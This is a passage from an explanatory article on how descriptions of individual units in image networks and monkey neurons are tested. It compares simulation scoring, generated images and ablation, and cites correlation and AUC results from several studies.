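One unit shows why a sum can help. Snow and skiing produce its highest activations, while dog-like animals produce weaker ones. Descriptions based on the top photographs mention only the snow. Generated images of ski slopes would probably activate this unit very strongly, but they wouldn't show that it also responds to dog-like animals.

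### Simulation scoring in 2026

*LINE* added simulation scoring to its evaluation because CoSy's scores do not pass both sanity checks, and because a method that searches with generated images might simply do well on tests that use them.

The two measures sometimes ranked the methods differently. On both networks trained on the scene photographs of Places365, LINE had a clearly higher AUC than Describe-and-Dissect but a lower correlation. For the ResNet50, the AUCs were 0.94 and 0.84 respectively, and the correlations were 0.036 and 0.057. The paper concludes from the overall results that its labels fit the full range of activations. That conclusion seems too strong with correlations this close to zero, although LINE comes first on average.

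Scores from different studies are not comparable. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of late ResNet50 units had an average correlation of 0.19 in the 2024 study and 0.033 in *LINE*, and it is unclear why.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the method to sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activity as a large set of features, ideally with only a few active at once. The researchers divided each image into a four-by-four grid and had a model caption every square. A language model read the captions and activations for five of a feature's top images, wrote a description, and used it to predict the activations in five other top images and five random ones.

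Average correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image collection. Shuffling the captions in one combination reduced the correlation from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carried useful information. In a small survey on two features, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 across images, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

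The choice of images is a weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation stops passing the extra labels test when half the images come from the top of the range and half are random. Suppose a description is too broad because it also covers something that appears in one photograph in a hundred. Five random photographs would include an example only about 5 per cent of the time, so the mistake would usually go unnoticed. Chiaburu and colleagues use many grid squares per image, but the extra squares don't add more kinds of scene.

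### What each method can detect

Simulation scoring can show that a description covers only part of what a unit responds to, because every strong response that the description fails to predict lowers the correlation between predicted and actual responses. The score also depends on weak and moderate responses. Images generated from the description can't show that the description is incomplete or how well it predicts weaker responses.

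Generated images and edited pairs are better at separating things that always occur together in a collection, such as dogs and the grass they stand on. Generated images also help with rare features. If something appears in one photograph in 50,000, a test set of 10,000 will probably contain no example, but an image model can produce 50.

Simulation scoring does not depend on how well an image model draws, but it can fail if SigLIP misinterprets the description. In Oikarinen and Weng's example, the simulator may not connect the word "leporid" with the animals it covers, such as rabbits. SigLIP would probably also misinterpret a phrase about the exact angle of an edge, so simulation scoring would not solve the difficulties with V1.

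Predicting responses directly from a hypothesis could still be very useful for monkey neurons, because it needs neither an image model nor a twin. A model could use the hypothesis about a neuron to predict the neuron's response to each photograph the monkey saw, then compare the predictions with the recorded spikes. Noise would lower the correlation between them, but the hypothesis written for a neuron should still predict its responses better than hypotheses written for other neurons. Lad and colleagues do not report such a test.

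### Four claims about a unit

"This unit responds to volcanoes" can stand for at least four claims, and each needs different evidence.

Generated images directly test the claim that **volcanoes can drive the unit**, provided that the images show volcanoes and that suitable control images produce weaker responses. Varied scenes and edited pairs help to rule out the possibility that the unit is responding to smoke, sunsets or other things the image model tends to add. For the macaque neurons, the evidence so far supports this claim only for their digital twins. Lad and colleagues write that descriptions "capture" the selectivity of most neurons, which suggests more than their pass rates support.

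The claim that volcanoes are what usually activate a unit is about the images it normally receives, so testing it requires a representative sample of those images. Simulation scoring can provide evidence, as can counting how many of all the photographs that produce a strong response show volcanoes. The answer can change with the sample, since a unit might respond mostly to volcanoes in a collection of landscapes and mostly to bonfires in a collection of holiday pictures.

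No finite test can prove that **nothing else drives the unit**, but one good counterexample can refute it. Researchers can look for photographs that produce a strong response but don't fit the description. They can also optimise images from several starting points and see whether a different feature emerges. Removing the volcano from a photograph, as *LINE* did, shows that the rest of that scene was not enough to drive the unit, but a bonfire might still drive it. A correlation near 1 across a broad set of images would be strong evidence for the claim, but the published averages are far below that.

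Showing the unit more images cannot establish that the network uses the unit's response to volcanoes, because that concerns what happens after the unit responds. Researchers have to change the unit's activation and observe the output. They can't assume the response matters, because the satellite-image classifier was just as accurate without Describe-and-Dissect's "fishing" units.

Oikarinen and Weng set units throughout a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. The 15 photographs that most activated a unit accounted for an average of 0.26 per cent of its total effect. The most activating tenth of the photographs accounted for 31 per cent, and the most activating half for 77 per cent. A description based on 15 extreme images may therefore be accurate about those images but capture little of what the unit contributes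 to the network.

They also replaced each unit's activations with the ones predicted from its description. A score of 1 means the replacement leaves the network's loss on every image unchanged, and 0 means the description is no better than always using the unit's average activation. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions averaged 0.02 and the weighted sums 0.07.

The equivalent experiment in a monkey would involve silencing or stimulating the neuron while the animal performs a visual task. The results would be much harder to interpret than in a network, because many other neurons carry similar information and the animal might do just as well without this one.
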